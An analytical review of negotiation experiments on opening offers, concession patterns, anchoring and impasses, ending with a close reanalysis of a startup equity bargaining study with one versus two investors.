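Concessions had the strongest effects in *Determinants of bargaining behavior in a bilateral monopoly situation*, where the subjects played buyers. When the scripted seller became softer during the session, the buyers became tougher, as level-of-aspiration theory predicts. When the seller's rate of concession stayed the same, so did the buyers'. The size of the seller's first concession had no significant effect, but a first concession is different from an opening offer, so this doesn't show that opening offers are unimportant.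 The defensibility of the two sides' positions also affected the buyers' initial goals and early concessions.

### Coming down from an extreme demand

Benton, Kelley and Liebling (1972), in *Effects of extremity of offers and concession rate on the outcomes of bargaining*, had 278 undergraduates divide money with an opponent. The two could communicate only by exchanging demands, and no division stood out as fair. Some subjects faced an opponent who demanded the largest possible share throughout, and others faced one who held out for a "minimum-win" share, just enough to come out ahead. For the rest, the opponent opened by demanding the largest possible share and, if refused, slowly came down to the minimum-win share.

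The opponent who came down earned the most. It is unsurprising that this worked better than never conceding, but it also worked better than a constant modest demand, which is more informative. Suppose there were 10 dollars to divide and 6 counted as a minimum win. One opponent would demand 6 from the start, and the other would start at 10 and come down to 6. Both were eventually willing to accept the same terms, yet the one who began with the extreme demand did better. Some subjects may have accepted a demand on the way down, and others may have been readier to accept the last one after seeing the opponent give way. Subjects who faced the conceding opponent also felt more satisfied with the result and more responsible for it.

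The experiment had no script that opened modestly and then conceded, so it can't show whether a concession is worth more after an extreme opening. Unlike the subjects of Liebert and Yukl, its subjects also answered extreme demands early on with more extreme offers of their own. As time ran out, however, their offers shifted sharply towards divisions that were unfavourable to them.

Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie asked students to accept or reject a seller's final offer of $12,000 to settle a hypothetical dispute over a defective car. Students who were first offered $2,000 were more likely to settle than those first offered $10,000. Korobkin and Guthrie attribute this to the opening offer anchoring the students' expectations. But the seller had also conceded $10,000 in one version and only $2,000 in the other, so students who felt obliged to reciprocate the larger concession would also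 have been more likely to settle.

### Early toughness followed by matching

MacMurray and Lawler combined toughness and reciprocity in a single script. Eighty-four people played a buyer of iron ore against a scripted seller for up to 17 rounds. The instructions set the buyer's starting price at $5.00 a ton and the seller's at $12.00. Over the first four rounds, a tough seller came down by a total of $1.00 and a soft one by $3.00. From the fifth round, both matched the buyer's concessions in full.

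After four rounds, buyers had raised their offers by an average of $1.76 against the soft seller and $1.11 against the tough one, as the reciprocity theory predicts. But by the second-to-last offer, they had conceded more to the tough seller ($2.99) than to the soft one ($2.48). Buyers rated the tough seller as firmer and less reasonable, but only their ratings of firmness were related to how much they conceded.

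Much of the reversal follows from the script. After the fourth round, the average buyer was offering $6.11 against the tough seller's demand of $11.00, and $6.76 against the soft seller's demand of $9.00. Since the seller then matched each concession, the two sides would have met near the midpoint of those offers, at about $8.56 with the tough seller and $7.88 with the soft one. A buyer who wanted a deal had to concede more to the tough seller, even if the buyer's target had not changed. MacMurray and Lawler accept that a tough stance must produce greater yielding overall if the two sides are to agree. Their result is therefore weak evidence that aspirations fell. But because both sellers opened at $12.00, it does show that a seller's early concessions can change how much a buyer later concedes.

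MacMurray and Lawler also varied whether the seller's first four concessions grew, stayed constant or shrank. Buyers conceded more in those rounds when the seller's concessions shrank, an average of $1.71 against $1.30 for the other two patterns, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the end. The effect of the pattern did not depend on the seller's overall toughness.

Much larger experiments have since found a clearer disadvantage for people who receive shrinking concessions. *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (2021) covers seven studies with 2,311 people and gives the example of successive offers at $1,500, $1,210, $1,180 and $1,170. People who received such offers made less ambitious counteroffers in five studies and reached worse deals in one of those five. They expected little further movement and thought that the other side was closer to its limit. People may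 use the size of a concession to predict what is still to come, which would also explain why buyers became tougher when a scripted seller's concessions were growing.

Concessions can be reciprocal without staying the same size throughout. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, citing Esser and Komorita's experiments, reports that negotiators usually match each other's concessions and make smaller ones as they approach agreement. The 2021 research found, however, that most negotiators do not naturally make steadily shrinking concessions. People may concede less near the end without making every concession smaller than the one before.

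### What toughness costs in lost deals

Hamner (1974) found more impasses when the scripted opponent returned only part of the subject's concessions. Esser and Komorita (1975) found more impasses when the opponent delayed returning concessions. Maxwell and colleagues (2003) compared an opponent who returned 20 per cent of each concession with one who returned all of it, and found no significant difference in agreement rates. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, note that these three experiments had only 16 to 24 people in each condition.

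An experiment with groups of that size can easily miss a large effect. If the true impasse rates were 20 and 40 per cent, an experiment with 20 people in each group would detect the difference only a little more than a quarter of the time. Mertes and colleagues calculated the test for Maxwell's experiment themselves, and their result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Maxwell's experiment is therefore poor evidence that reciprocity has no effect on agreement.

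Mertes and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 173 people each played the buyer of a factory in an online chat. The experimenter played the seller from a script that included arguments and prices. The buyer could build a new factory for 30 million euros and the seller had another offer of 12 million, which left a wide bargaining zone. Every negotiation started with offers of 11 million from the buyer and 31 million from the seller, so any difference in impasses had to come from the concessions.

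One version of the seller matched the buyer's concessions. If the buyer kept conceding until the offers met, the price would be 21 million, the midpoint of the opening offers and an equal split of the surplus. The toughest version returned only a quarter of each concession. For the offers to meet, the buyer would have to come up by 16 million while the seller came down by 4 million, giving a price of 27 million. The seller's concession fraction would be 0.2, and the buyer would gain 3 million instead of 9 million. A buyer who raised the offer by only 8 million would face a final demand of 29 million from the tough seller, compared with 23 million from the matching one.

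The tough concessions led to more impasses. To find out why, Mertes and colleagues added two intermediate scripts that conceded equal amounts overall, only one of which was meant to look like a breach of reciprocity. They concluded that the loss of value, not the broken norm, had caused the extra impasses. Buyers who faced tough concessions became angrier and more inclined to think that the seller did not want an agreement, and these reactions accounted for at least part of the effect. The anger could have been a response to an unequal deal as well as to a broken norm. Mertes and colleagues note that they cannot separate a loss of value from unfairness in a negotiation over price alone, because whatever one side loses the other gains.

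### Pooled results

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of hardline and softline bargaining. More than 7,000 people took part in the experiments, according to *Negotiation strategies*, a report in the trade press. Hardline bargainers got better economic results, based on 135 comparisons, but softline bargainers did better on socioemotional outcomes, such as how satisfied people were and how they saw the relationship, based on 30 comparisons.

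Hüffmeier and colleagues found that hardline bargainers did best when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was male, when they were instructed to maximise their own results and when they knew the bargaining zone. The last condition makes sense because a bargainer who knows the other side's limit can hold out for a price close to it with less risk of demanding one the other side can't accept. Softline bargainers did best when they accurately reciprocated the other side's concessions. Hüffmeier and colleagues had also expected the soft approach to do better than the hard one when impasses were likely and costly, but it did not.

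These averages cannot show whether openings or concessions matter more, because hardline bargaining, as Mertes and colleagues describe it, can include high first offers, small concessions, threats and deception. The economic advantage may also look larger than it is if studies leave out failed talks. Mertes and colleagues complain that many experiments exclude impasses when analysing other results, or discourage them through instructions and payments.

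### Limits of the method

The stakes in these experiments were often small. MacMurray and Lawler told buyers that each 25 cents on the price of a ton of ore would change their pay by 10 cents, but then paid everyone $3.00. Mertes and colleagues paid a fixed 15 euros so that people would not feel pushed into agreeing, which meant that a buyer lost nothing by walking away from a profitable deal. Their impasses may therefore overstate how often people would refuse a tough seller if refusing lost them money. In most of the earlier experiments, the opponent sent only numbers, so subjects could not ask for a reason or offer one.

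Another drawback of a fixed script is that it makes the same concessions to a generous buyer as to a stubborn one. The subject therefore cannot influence the opponent, although both theories are about how bargainers influence each other. Matching scripts do respond to the subject, but more precisely than real opponents probably would.

Nagler and colleagues therefore analysed 119 online negotiations over the sale of a custom-built machine, in which buyer and seller both chose their own offers. The participants were graduate business students, and those with the highest profits could win flight vouchers. First offers influenced all later concessions on both sides, but the size of a concession did not depend on the one the other side had just made. This is hard to reconcile with either theory, since both predict that people react to their opponent's concessions. Sellers who opened higher and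 buyers who opened lower made larger concessions on average, though they also had further to move to reach a deal. The two sides' average concessions had a weak positive correlation of 0.23, so bargainers may still have matched each other to some extent over the whole negotiation, even if they did not do so from one offer to the next.

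## Experiments that vary the first offer

Experimenters who script an opponent choose every offer on one side. Others control only the start of the bargaining. Some randomly choose who makes the first offer and let that party set the terms. Others present some people with an ambitious first offer and others with a moderate one, then let the recipients respond or negotiate.

Experimenters need to choose at random who makes the first offer, because people with good alternatives may prefer to go first and would probably get better prices anyway. Random assignment shows whether going first helps when people make the offers they would normally make, including timid ones. To measure how much the ambition of the first offer affects the price, experimenters can assign the offer itself.

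### Going first

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports the best-known experiments on who makes the first offer. In all three, the party that opened got the better price, whether it was the buyer or the seller, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage of going first disappeared when Galinsky and Mussweiler had recipients think about the opener's alternatives to a deal, the opener's reservation value or their own target.

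The link between the first offer and the final price may not have disappeared completely. Orr and Guthrie put the correlation at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.34 in the groups that thought about these things. In the comparison groups of the second and third experiments, it was around 0.8, judging by the effect sizes that *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) lists for them. So the link became much weaker, but each group had only 16 to 20 negotiations. With 16 negotiations, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.75.

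Going first can also backfire. A seller who asks for 80 for a bicycle loses out if the buyer would have opened at 85. Columbia Business School, summarising later work by Galinsky and others, advises people to open only when they know the item's market value and what both sides think it is worth.

### The pooled evidence

Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 effects from 90 studies with a total of 16,334 participants. They express most results as *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) within the groups, corrected for small samples. If bicycle prices typically vary by about 5 around their average, a *g* of 0.42 means the group averages differ by 2.1. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

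In the table, positive numbers are good for the party making the first offer, or the more ambitious one. The effect differs between settings, so the last column shows the range in which about 80 per cent of true effects should fall.

| Outcome | Number of effects | Average | 80 per cent range of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms won by opening instead of responding | 80 | g = 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Link between size of first offer and agreed terms | 53 | r = 0.62 (g = 1.56) | 0.29 to 2.83 |
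| Terms won by an ambitious instead of a moderate offer | 187 | g = 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
| Chance of a deal after an ambitious offer | 13 | g = −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
| Recipient's experience of an ambitious offer | 41 | g = −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

The advantage of going first is the least secure of these results. If prices follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.42 means a randomly chosen opener does better than a randomly chosen responder about 62% of the time. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and Petrowsky and colleagues found signs of this bias in the research on price. Four methods of correcting for it put the first-mover advantage between −0.13 and 0.32, and only the highest estimate differed clearly from zero. Corrected estimates for ambitious offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, about half the original figure or less. The link between the size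 of the offer and the agreed terms remained strong after correction.

The figure of 1.14 for ambitious offers also depends on which offers the experimenters happened to compare. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point between the two offers adds about 0.045 to g, so opening at $1,100 instead of $1,000 would have an effect of about 0.45. Of the 187 comparisons, 102 come from four articles in which people read a scenario and made a single counteroffer. Petrowsky and colleagues use counteroffers as a stand-in for agreed terms, having found no significant difference between the two. They also weighted the data so that studies with many comparisons would not dominate. Still, much of this evidence covers only the reply to a first offer, before anyone has made a concession.

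The correlation of 0.62 is higher than the 0.497 that Orr and Guthrie found in 2006 by pooling 19 results from 16 articles. Their analysis also included numbers other than first offers, such as a tip about the seller's alternatives. They interpret 0.497 as a rise of about fifty cents in the final price for each extra dollar in the opening offer, but that is correct only if opening offers and final prices vary by the same amount. If opening offers typically vary by $20 and final prices by $5, a correlation of 0.497 means a rise of only about 12 cents per dollar.

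For the same reason, we can't infer the concession fraction from a correlation. If every buyer opens at 60 and every seller concedes half of the gap, the correlation between the seller's demand and the price is 1. It is also 1 if every seller concedes nine tenths of the gap, although a higher demand then raises the price far less.

Orr and Guthrie also found a weaker correlation, 0.38, when recipients knew something about the other side's position, compared with 0.54 when they had little information. This fits Galinsky and Mussweiler's results. Orr and Guthrie report a similar drop to 0.37 for experienced negotiators, but that figure is hard to accept because the two studies their table lists as expert had correlations of 0.39 and 0.78.

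### Why a number from an opponent might work

Orr and Guthrie describe four explanations of anchoring. People may assume that anyone who mentions a number has a good reason for it. They may adjust from the number but stop too early. The number may stay in their minds and influence any other number they think of. Or it may bring to mind facts consistent with it, an explanation psychologists call *selective accessibility*.

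Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler tested whether a number alone was enough to influence an estimate. They asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then asked some to estimate its height and others its width. The number influenced estimates of height much more than estimates of width, so its effect depended on what it referred to.

Selective accessibility can explain this, since thinking about a very tall gate brings tall features to mind. Galinsky applies the idea to prices in *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (HBS Working Knowledge). A high list price draws an estate agent's attention to spacious rooms and a new roof, while a low price makes a mechanic notice a car's worn belts instead of its low mileage. Selective accessibility would also explain why thinking about the opener's weaknesses helps the recipient, who then has facts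 in mind that weigh against the opening offer.

In bargaining, the first offer comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, and the recipient may react to it without changing their opinion of the item. In *Tandem anchoring* (2015), Ames and Mason studied offers stated as a range, such as asking "$7,200 to $7,600" for a car. They argue that recipients use both ends of the range to judge the seller's reservation value and how impolite a very low counteroffer would seem. A buyer could therefore bid more because the seller's reservation value seems high, or to avoid being rude.

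Petrowsky and colleagues tested several such explanations together in two experiments with 2,121 people in the United States, all playing buyers. In one, 1,052 people bargained to buy a pharmaceutical plant for at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. The buyers predicted how likely the talks were to fail, rated the relationship, and then made up to four counteroffers. The seller rejected every counteroffer below the opening demand and asked for more. In the other experiment, 1,069 people bargained over several terms in the sale of a café.

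Higher demands drew higher counteroffers. For the plant, each additional $5 million in the demand raised the first counteroffer by about a third of a standard deviation and the last by about half of one. But the seller never conceded, so the later counteroffers reflect both the opening demand and the pressure of that refusal.

Higher demands also made buyers expect failure more often. The demand accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in these predictions for the plant, and 15 per cent for the café. The predictions don't measure how often real talks would fail. Petrowsky and colleagues did record which buyers eventually met the seller's opening demand, but for three of the four demands, meeting them meant paying more than the plant was worth.

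Petrowsky and colleagues' detailed results are hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract that selective accessibility drove the effect on counteroffers. Buyers who said that the first offer had made them think of the plant's advantages did bid more. But buyers who received a higher demand reported thinking of those advantages less, so this process should have lowered their bids. The reports about adjusting too little also ran opposite to the expected pattern. Only the seller's apparent power fitted it. Higher demands made the seller seem more powerful, and buyers bid more to sellers who seemed powerful.

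Petrowsky and colleagues acknowledge these reversals and suggest that anger at an extreme demand may stop buyers from thinking about the plant's good points. People may also be poor at reporting how a number influenced them, especially when asked after bidding, as they were here. These experiments confirm that first offers change counteroffers but don't establish why.

The case that anger causes impasse is stronger. Higher demands made buyers angrier, and angry buyers were more likely to expect failure. In the plant sale, anger accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in expected deals that the measured reactions could explain, and in the café sale it accounted for 52 per cent. In *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012), Schweinsberg and colleagues likewise found in two experiments that extreme first offers offended people and made them walk away.

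### Several issues at once

First offers have smaller effects when the parties negotiate over several issues. In the pooled studies, the average effect on agreed terms (g) was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. The effect does not shrink steadily, perhaps because only five studies had exactly two issues. In the two experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, a higher demand also raised final counteroffers less for the café, which involved more issues, than for the plant. But the café and the plant differ in other ways too, and the differences in expected impasses and in buyers' ratings of the relationship could easily be due to chance.

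When a negotiation covers several issues, the first offer can reveal the opener's priorities. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter both want the candidate to work in the same city. If the candidate asks for that city first, the recruiter can pretend to object, then agree in exchange for a lower salary. In three experiments by Loschelder and colleagues that the meta-analysis includes, openers whose offers revealed such priorities mostly did worse than responders. Openers whose offers did not reveal them did better.

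The parties can also trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. If a buyer cares mainly about the delivery date and the seller mainly about the price, a price demand no longer determines what the buyer gives up overall. On average, going first was still not a disadvantage in these more complex negotiations.

### Counting the deals that failed

Studies usually measure the effect of a first offer on price only among pairs that reached a deal. This can make a tough opening look better than it is, even when participants were randomly assigned to face it.

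Suppose a bicycle seller meets three buyers with limits of 85, 95 and 105. After a moderate opening, they pay 80, 85 and 90, an average of 85. After a tough opening, the buyer with the lowest limit leaves and the other two still pay 85 and 90. The average price among deals rises to 87.5, although neither buyer pays more. The seller's average gain over the dealer's 75 falls from 10 to about 8.3, counting the lost sale as zero.

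If buyers leave because they are angry, and angry buyers have the same limits as calm ones, the average price among deals is accurate. But it still doesn't measure what the seller can expect to earn, because it leaves out negotiations that end without a deal.

The appendix to the meta-analysis includes Schweinsberg and colleagues' first experiment, which compared opening demands of £280 and £140. The higher demand did far better in the 35 cases that ended in a deal (g = 5.38), but worse across all 69 cases, including impasses (g = −0.50).

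According to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School objects to the advice to open aggressively because a higher risk of impasse could outweigh the better price. He adds that some earlier research left impasses out, and that people in experiments may be keener to agree than negotiators elsewhere.

Petrowsky and colleagues answered the complaint about impasses by analysing them separately, and found that ambitious offers do cause more. However, they had only 13 effects from seven studies, and three of those compare offers that differ by less than 0.3 per cent, such as $325,499 and $324,599, a difference unlikely to make many buyers walk away. For the £280 and £140 demands, the effects on impasse ranged from −0.50 to −1.09. The average of −0.42 may therefore understate the risk of impasse after an extreme opening.

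The average effects of an ambitious offer on price and on impasses don't show which effect is larger in money. By the usual conversion, a g of −0.42 means that an ambitious offer roughly doubles the odds of failure. If a moderate demand earns the bicycle seller 5 when it succeeds and fails one time in ten, the ambitious demand fails about 19 times in 100 and is worth making if a successful sale then earns about 5.6. With the strongest effect, −1.09, it would fail 44 or 45 times in 100 and would need to earn about 8.1. When deals rarely fail, a small gain in price can therefore justify a modest rise in the risk of failure, but an opening that offends people needs a much better price.

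Bazerman's point that participants are too keen to agree applies to most of the meta-analysis, since 366 of its 374 effects come from written scenarios, laboratories and classrooms. The study of 26 million eBay negotiations described by ESMT Berlin examines the same trade-off between price and impasse outside the laboratory.

In *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), Maaravi and colleagues suggest that strong anchors can bring short-term gains but long-term losses, because the other side resents them and negotiators who use them get a bad reputation. Lipp and colleagues report that participants who faced a strong anchor were less willing to negotiate with the same party again. But 357 of the 374 pooled effects come from one-time encounters, in which the opener never has to deal with that reluctance, so the pooled result can't measure how much it would hurt the opener later.

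### First offers and counteroffers together

Most of these experiments treat the first offer as the only anchor, but the counteroffer may also act as one. Lipp and colleagues examined both in an experiment with 190 people. Harsher counteroffers drew larger monetary concessions but reduced satisfaction. On a seven-point scale, buyers' satisfaction fell from 5.3 after the mildest counteroffer to 2.6 after the harshest, and sellers' fell from 5.6 to 2.1.

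In a second experiment, Lipp and colleagues analysed 212 people who bargained in pairs over a pharmaceutical plant. The buyer could build a new plant for 25 million euros, and the seller could sell the existing one for parts for 17 million. The researchers assigned the first offer, and each pair then exchanged offers online for up to ten minutes with no other communication. The table gives group averages in millions of euros. The prices come only from pairs that agreed, and the last column gives the share of pairs that failed to agree, counting only those whose opener made the assigned offer.

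| First offer | Counteroffer | Midpoint of the two | Price | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller asks 23 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 0 of 18 |
| Seller asks 27 | 20.7 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 2 of 22 |
| Seller asks 31 | 20.8 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 0 of 16 |
| Buyer offers 19 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 2 of 19 |
| Buyer offers 15 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 0 of 22 |
| Buyer offers 11 | 25.9 | 18.5 | 20.3 | 7 of 24 |

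The counteroffers hardly changed with the first offer. Lipp and colleagues think this is because both parties knew their own alternatives and several other figures, such as past valuations of the plant. The price still changed with the first offer, so in this experiment the effect must have come mainly through the concessions that followed rather than through the counteroffer.

When sellers opened at 27 instead of 23, the average price was 3.0 higher. Opening at 31 instead of 27 added only another 0.9, which could be due to chance.

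For buyers, even that small gain disappears once failed negotiations are included. Those who opened at 11 and reached a deal saved an average of 4.7 compared with building a new plant, but the average falls to 3.3 if the seven failures are counted as zero. Buyers who opened at 15 saved 3.4 and never failed. Sellers who opened at 31 did better than those who opened at 27, even with failures included. Each group had only about 20 pairs, so either comparison could easily change in a larger experiment. Buyers facing a demand of 31 paid more on average than a new plant would have cost. They could earn a bonus of at most one euro, so some may have preferred any deal to none, as Bazerman suspects.

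The counteroffer also predicted the price. After a mild first offer, a counteroffer 1 million higher went with a price about 0.76 million higher. After an extreme first offer, the price was only 0.35 million higher. Lipp and colleagues conclude that the counteroffer works like a first offer but less strongly. However, they assigned only the first offer in this experiment. A buyer who counters at 18 instead of 21 may be more determined to pay little, and would perhaps have got a lower price even after countering at 21. The experiment with 190 people assigned the counteroffer at random but had no final price. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that a counteroffer changes the outcome, but they don't measure by how much.

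Lipp and colleagues then looked for *mediators*, steps through which the counteroffer might influence the result. They identified the opener's next offer, the average size of the opener's concessions and the total number of offers. The average concession of the person who made the counteroffer was not a mediator, so a tough counteroffer seems to help mainly by getting the opener to concede more. The role of the number of offers is less clear, because Lipp and colleagues say that extra offers moved the price further from the first offer but report a negative indirect effect, which would mean the reverse.

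Pairs that start further apart must concede more to reach a deal, so some of this is arithmetic, as in MacMurray and Lawler's experiment. Lipp and colleagues also found that when the buyer made the counteroffer, each extra million between the two opening offers put the price about 0.45 million further from the first offer. The result would be close to this if the side that opened always conceded a little under half of the gap.

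Given these results, treating openings and concessions as rival causes is misleading. If a high demand raises the price by leading the buyer to concede more, a statistical analysis that includes both may attribute the demand's effect to the buyer's concessions. A more useful question is how the concession fraction changes after a tougher opening. Based on the averages in the table, sellers conceded about 0.50 of the gap after asking for 23 and 0.56 after asking for 31. Those who asked for 31 would have had to concede 0.94 to bring the price back to 21.4. For buyers, the fraction rose from 0.51 after an offer of 19 to 0.62 after an offer of 11, but it would have had to reach 0.77 to cancel the effect of the lower offer. Tougher openers therefore gave back part of what they had asked for, but among the pairs that reached a deal, they kept much of the rest.

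## A startup equity experiment: openings, agreement rates and final shares

When experimenters assign the first offer, they learn how it affects the price but not which offers people would have chosen. In free bargaining, researchers can observe those choices, how often talks fail and where the successful ones end. Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026), in *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, report all of this for 290 people who bargained for money over shares in an imaginary company. They conclude that final shares tend towards the midpoint of the opening offers, and that entrepreneurs get less from two investors than from one because the openings differ, not because the parties concede differently. Their tables include enough averages to check both conclusions.

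### The bargaining game

An entrepreneur wants to raise 200 points. A funded startup has a one in five chance of succeeding, in which case it is worth 11 times the money invested. Otherwise it is worth the money invested. Its expected value is therefore three times the investment, or 600 points if the entrepreneur raises the full 200.

In some sessions, one investor held all 200 points. In others, two investors held 100 each, and the entrepreneur bargained with each of them separately. Investors had to invest all their points or none, so the parties bargained only over the percentage of the startup each investor would receive. They had 90 seconds of free bargaining if there was one investor and 180 seconds if there were two. They could not see each other or send messages, and when there were two investors, neither could see what the entrepreneur was offering the other.

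If the talks failed, an investor kept the money. The entrepreneur's outside option was zero in some sessions and 160 points in others, which represented a business that could survive on a smaller scale without funding. An entrepreneur who signed only one of two investors kept half of the 160 points.

The subjects kept the same role for 6 to 10 rounds and bargained with a randomly chosen partner or pair of partners in each. They were paid for one randomly chosen round and earned $17.50 on average. Each subject bargained under two kinds of contract. With *common stock*, an investor with 40 per cent receives 40 per cent of the startup's final value. With *preferred stock*, investors get at least their money back before the entrepreneur receives anything. The results below are for common stock unless they mention preferred stock.

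With a single investor, the bargaining zone was wide. A third of 600 is 200, so an investor who cares only about the expected payoff should accept any share above 33.3 per cent. An entrepreneur with no outside option gains from any deal that leaves them something, and one with an outside option of 160 points gains as long as the investor takes less than 73.3 per cent. A cautious investor might well refuse a share near the lower end of this zone because of the risk. A 37 per cent share returns 222 points on average, but the investor has an 80 per cent chance of getting back only 74 of the original 200.

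### One investor or two

Kagan and colleagues' model predicts that entrepreneurs do better with two investors. In the model, each entrepreneur-investor pair reaches Nash's solution while taking the other pair's deal as given. If everyone cares only about expected payoffs, the two members of a pair then gain equally from agreeing with each other. With one investor, who receives a share s, and no outside option for the entrepreneur, this means

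600s − 200 = 600(1 − s),

so s is two thirds. The entrepreneur keeps only one third, because the investor has to recover 200 points before gaining anything.

With two investors who each receive s, an entrepreneur who fails to agree with one of them can still sign the other. The startup then has an expected value of 300, and the entrepreneur keeps 300(1 − s). The condition becomes

600s − 100 = 600(1 − 2s) − 300(1 − s),

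so s is 26.7 per cent and the entrepreneur keeps 46.7 per cent. Having a second investor makes it less costly to walk away from the first.

An earlier draft of *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining* includes a survey of 119 people with entrepreneurial experience. About 43 per cent expected an entrepreneur whose startup had no value of its own to do better with two investors than with one, and 18.5 per cent expected the opposite.

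The experiment found the opposite. In the table, the entrepreneur's share is the average among deals that raised all 200 points, while the expected profit covers every round, including those without a deal.

| Investors and outside option | Full funding | One of two signs | No deal | Predicted share | Actual share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, none | 82.9% | | 17.1% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 215.6 |
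| Two, none | 77.1% | 20.8% | 2.1% | 46.7% | 34.8% | 195.4 |
| One, 160 | 77.6% | | 22.4% | 46.7% | 48.4% | 260.7 |
| Two, 160 | 72.5% | 23.3% | 4.2% | 57.3% | 34.4% | 221.1 |

With two investors, entrepreneurs kept 8.5 percentage points less when they had no outside option and 14 points less when they had an outside option, but they also failed to reach a deal far less often. Without an outside option, these effects roughly cancelled out, and the difference in expected profit could be due to chance. Entrepreneurs with an outside option clearly earned less when there were two investors.

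Kagan and colleagues suggest that the model overstates the bargaining power entrepreneurs get from being able to turn to the other investor. If an entrepreneur believes that failing with one investor means failing with both, the term 300(1 − s) drops out of the second equation and the entrepreneur's predicted share falls to 22.2 per cent. The actual share, 34.8 per cent, is about halfway between the two predictions.

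### Settlements and midpoints

The next table compares the investor's average final share with the average opening offers. Where there are two investors, the figures are per investor. The last column gives the entrepreneur's concession fraction.

| Investors and outside option | Entrepreneur offers | Investor demands | Midpoint | Final share | Concession fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, none | 36.97% | 70.77% | 53.9% | 56.70% | 0.58 |
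| One, 160 | 40.30% | 65.13% | 52.7% | 51.65% | 0.46 |
| Two, none | 23.78% | 44.29% | 34.0% | 32.60% | 0.43 |
| Two, 160 | 23.31% | 44.54% | 33.9% | 32.82% | 0.45 |

For the first row, the appendix gives the investor's final share as 46.70 per cent, which must be a slip for 56.70. The main table gives these entrepreneurs 43.30 per cent, leaving 56.70 for the investor, and their average profit from a deal, 259.78 points, is 43.30 per cent of 600. Another table gives the same average as 44.30 per cent, which would still leave the investor 55.70. The earlier draft contains the same mismatch.

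The slip changes the result considerably. A settlement of 46.70 per cent would be seven points below the midpoint, and the investor would have made 71 per cent of the concessions. The settlement of 56.70 per cent is almost three points above the midpoint, and the entrepreneur made slightly more of the concessions than the investor.

With the corrected figure, all four averages are within three points of the midpoint, so Raiffa's rule predicts them well. The average openings also more than meet his condition. With a single investor, both were inside the bargaining zone, at least for people who care only about expected payoffs. The typical investor and the typical entrepreneur could each have accepted the other's first offer and still expected to gain, yet about one negotiation in five failed.

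An equal split of the surplus fits less well. With one investor, it would have given the investor 66.7 per cent when the entrepreneur had no outside option and 53.3 per cent when the entrepreneur had one. But these averages can't rule out another simple rule, that everyone gets an equal share of the company. With two investors, all three parties ended up with close to a third each, and the midpoint of 34 per cent is too close to a third to tell which one people were aiming for. A single investor got somewhat more than half. That share was closer to the midpoint than to half when the entrepreneur had no outside option, and between the two when the entrepreneur had one.

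The concession fractions are also approximate. They come from group averages, and the opening averages seem to include offers from talks that later failed, whereas the final shares cover only deals with full funding. If negotiators who opened with the toughest offers failed to agree most often, the pairs that did agree started closer together than the table suggests.

### Different openings or different concessions

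Kagan and colleagues attribute the gap between one and two investors to opening offers, and the openings are consistent with this. When the entrepreneur had no outside option, two investors together demanded 88.6 per cent of the company, and a single investor demanded 70.8 per cent. Entrepreneurs offered two investors a total of 47.6 per cent and a single investor 37.0 per cent. Each of the two investors provided half as much money as a single investor, but neither side halved the share it proposed for each investor.

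If every negotiation had settled at the midpoint of the average opening offers, two investors would together have received 14.2 points more than a single investor. They actually received 8.5 points more. When the entrepreneur had an outside option, the same calculation gives a gap of 15.1 points, and the actual gap was 14.0.

So openings account for nearly all of the difference when the entrepreneur had an outside option. Without one, the openings predict a difference about two thirds larger than the actual one, so concessions must have narrowed it. Entrepreneurs started from a worse position against two investors than against one, but they then gave up less of the distance, 43 per cent compared with 58 per cent.

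The gap of 8.5 points is uncertain. The sessions with one investor differed in whether subjects had practice rounds and which contract came first. When Kagan and colleagues controlled for these differences and for the subjects' age, gender and experience, the gap grew to 13.6 points, with a standard error of 5.3. This estimate is not directly comparable with the predicted 14.2, although it is closer, because the openings may also have differed between those sessions.

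With one investor, giving the entrepreneur an outside option of 160 points raised the entrepreneur's final share by 5 points, but moved the midpoint of the opening offers only 1.2 points in the entrepreneur's favour. Investors demanded 5.6 points less, but entrepreneurs offered 3.3 points more, even though they had less need of a deal. Most of the improvement therefore came after the opening offers, when investors gave up 54 per cent of the gap instead of 42 per cent. The changes in the opening offers could be due to chance, but the change in the final share probably wasn't (p = 0.027).

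Kagan and colleagues say that bargainers adjust their opening strategies to their bargaining power, and that these strategies then drive the outcome. Their averages with a single investor better fit an account in which a party with a good alternative can open as generously as anyone else but concede less.

Preferred stock protects investors from losses, so in theory they should accept a smaller share. With two investors, however, each opened about 5 points higher under preferred stock than under common stock. Kagan and colleagues suggest that each was trying not to do worse than the other. Entrepreneurs opened by offering each investor about 3 points less. The midpoint therefore rose by about one point, but the investors' final shares fell.

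| Two investors, share for each | Midpoint, common | Midpoint, preferred | Final, common | Final, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside option | 34.0% | 35.0% | 32.6% | 32.0% |
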